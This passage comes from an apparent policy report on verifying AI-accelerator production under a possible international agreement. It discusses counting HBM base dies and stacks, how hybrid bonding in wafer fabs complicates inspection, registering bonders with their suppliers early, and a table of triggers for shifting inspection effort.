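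Each stack needs one base die, so inspectors could compare the number of base dies a foundry ships with the number of stacks a memory maker declares. This check would work for both soldered and hybrid-bonded stacks, so it would be especially useful while both methods were in use. It would not catch a state that made its own base dies, which is easier to do for older HBM because its base dies come from an ordinary DRAM process.

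A custom stack may also be less useful to a thief. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's NVHBM design moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die and uses Nvidia's own connections. The memory controller is the circuit that manages reading and writing. A stolen stack would work only with a processor designed for it. That protection would weaken if Nvidia persuaded other chip designers to adopt the same connections.

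Putting memory on top of the processor would eventually have the opposite effect on records. SK Hynix now usually sends its stacks to another company for packaging, and that company's receipts give inspectors an independent check. A company that stacked the DRAM and joined it to the processor could do both at one site. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit, but they would lose those receipts. Samsung (2026) describes itself as the only company with leading capabilities in memory, logic manufacture and packaging, and promotes this as a "one-stop" service.

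Wang (2026), in *Samsung eyes zHBM products from 2029 as heat remains key hurdle*, reports that Samsung expects the first products with this design in 2029 or later. Samsung says zHBM will have less than half the thermal resistance of HBM5, which would help heat escape, but the memory would sit directly on a hot processor. Samsung is targeting eight times HBM5's performance but has shown only a concept model, so the target is not evidence of how a finished product would perform.

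### Bonders inside wafer fabs

Bonding may also move from packaging plants into the fabs that make the wafers. Zhang and colleagues point out that ASML's plans for future chipmaking already place it there. Bonding would then be a mid-production step, with more printing afterwards, so inspectors could no longer count all the dies as they arrived at a separate packaging plant.

A verifier would already be watching most advanced fabs, so bonding chips there could reduce the number of extra sites to watch. However, a large fab with shared bonders would make many products besides AI chips, unlike today's HBM lines.

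Samsung is an example of how mixed the bonding work could become. Its planned line at Pyeongtaek will serve both HBM and logic. Samsung Foundry also offers a hybrid bonding process, 3D Cube-H, for AI and other high-performance chips, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung debuts three next-generation memory technologies for AI data centers* reports that zHBM and two of the company's new flash memory products depend on wafer bonding. One of the flash products, which has more than 400 layers, uses it to stack the memory cells.

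Ordinary DRAM may also move to hybrid bonding. Kwon reports that SK Hynix has proposed making the memory cells and their control circuits separately, with the best process for each, and then joining them. Memory bonded directly to a processor will also not always indicate a data-centre accelerator. Downing (2026) reports in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* that PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer, plans to ship such memory in 2027 for AI devices outside data centres.

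Inspectors at a shared fab would therefore have to follow particular wafers and designs through the plant. That would take more time and reveal more trade secrets than counting stacks on an HBM line. An agreement would also need to define AI chips to include those with memory on top of the processor, or companies could argue that their new products contained no HBM stacks.

### Whether to register bonders now or wait

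The main reason to start early is that old machines are harder to find than new ones. Suppose a verifier never traces 3% of the bonders sold before it starts keeping a register, but misses only 0.5% of those delivered afterward. These rates are guesses. If Besi's total rises from 215 to 500 by the end of 2029, a verifier that starts now would miss about eight machines, while one that starts at the end of 2029 would miss 15. The seven extra machines could stack memory for about 170,000 accelerators a year in the slow case.

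Waiting would let the verifier learn whether memory makers will adopt hybrid bonding and which type of bonder they will use. Early inspections could take staff away from the HBM plants that matter today, and companies might resist disclosing their customer lists for a threat that may never appear.

These are good arguments against early inspections but weak ones against keeping records, because suppliers already know where they delivered their machines. Even before any international agreement, governments could require suppliers to record each bonder's serial number, model, buyer, delivery address and later servicing. They should require the same for wafer-to-wafer bonders, since nobody knows which type memory production will need, and for thermocompression bonders, which make HBM now.

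If memory never switched to hybrid bonding, keeping early records would create some unnecessary paperwork, but the records would still help to track accelerators with stacked logic. If memory did switch, the verifier would have information that it might not be able to recover later. The early records would still leave out Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales.

### When to shift effort

A verifier could use four observable events to decide when to move from keeping records to inspecting hybrid bonders, and when to reduce its work on solder machines.

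| Trigger | Situation in late 2026 | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Volume orders from memory makers | Samsung was still negotiating in July; SK Hynix reportedly ordered one integrated line | Confirm deliveries and find out what each line will make |
| A final JEDEC height limit for 20-high stacks | Under discussion | Prepare for hybrid-bonded HBM if the limit stays near 775 µm; expect more solder if it nears 1,000 µm |
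| A qualified hybrid-bonded HBM product | None announced | Start matching dies with stacks at the plants that make it |
| Retirement of solder machines | Suppliers are still adding capacity | Reduce monitoring only as inspectors confirm that machines are unusable |

Orders are the earliest sign of a switch, but they are easy to misread. One trial machine, such as the Hanwha bonder pictured on an SK Hynix production line in Yu's *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (2026), does not mean a switch has begun. Repeat orders for several production lines would be much stronger evidence, especially if the buyer said they were for HBM. Orders for a bonder made only for memory would be easier to interpret, but Besi is reportedly reluctant to change its design just for Samsung, according to TrendForce.

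A customer's approval of a hybrid-bonded HBM product would be better evidence than any order, because it would show that the process worked well enough to make memory for sale. TrendForce reports that the first such memory is expected to be used with Nvidia's Feynman processor.

Retiring the old thermocompression bonders will probably be the last step of the switch, and companies have little reason to announce it. A plant that replaces its bonders may sell them to a smaller manufacturer or keep them as spares, so an empty space on the production line would be weak evidence that they had permanently gone out of use.
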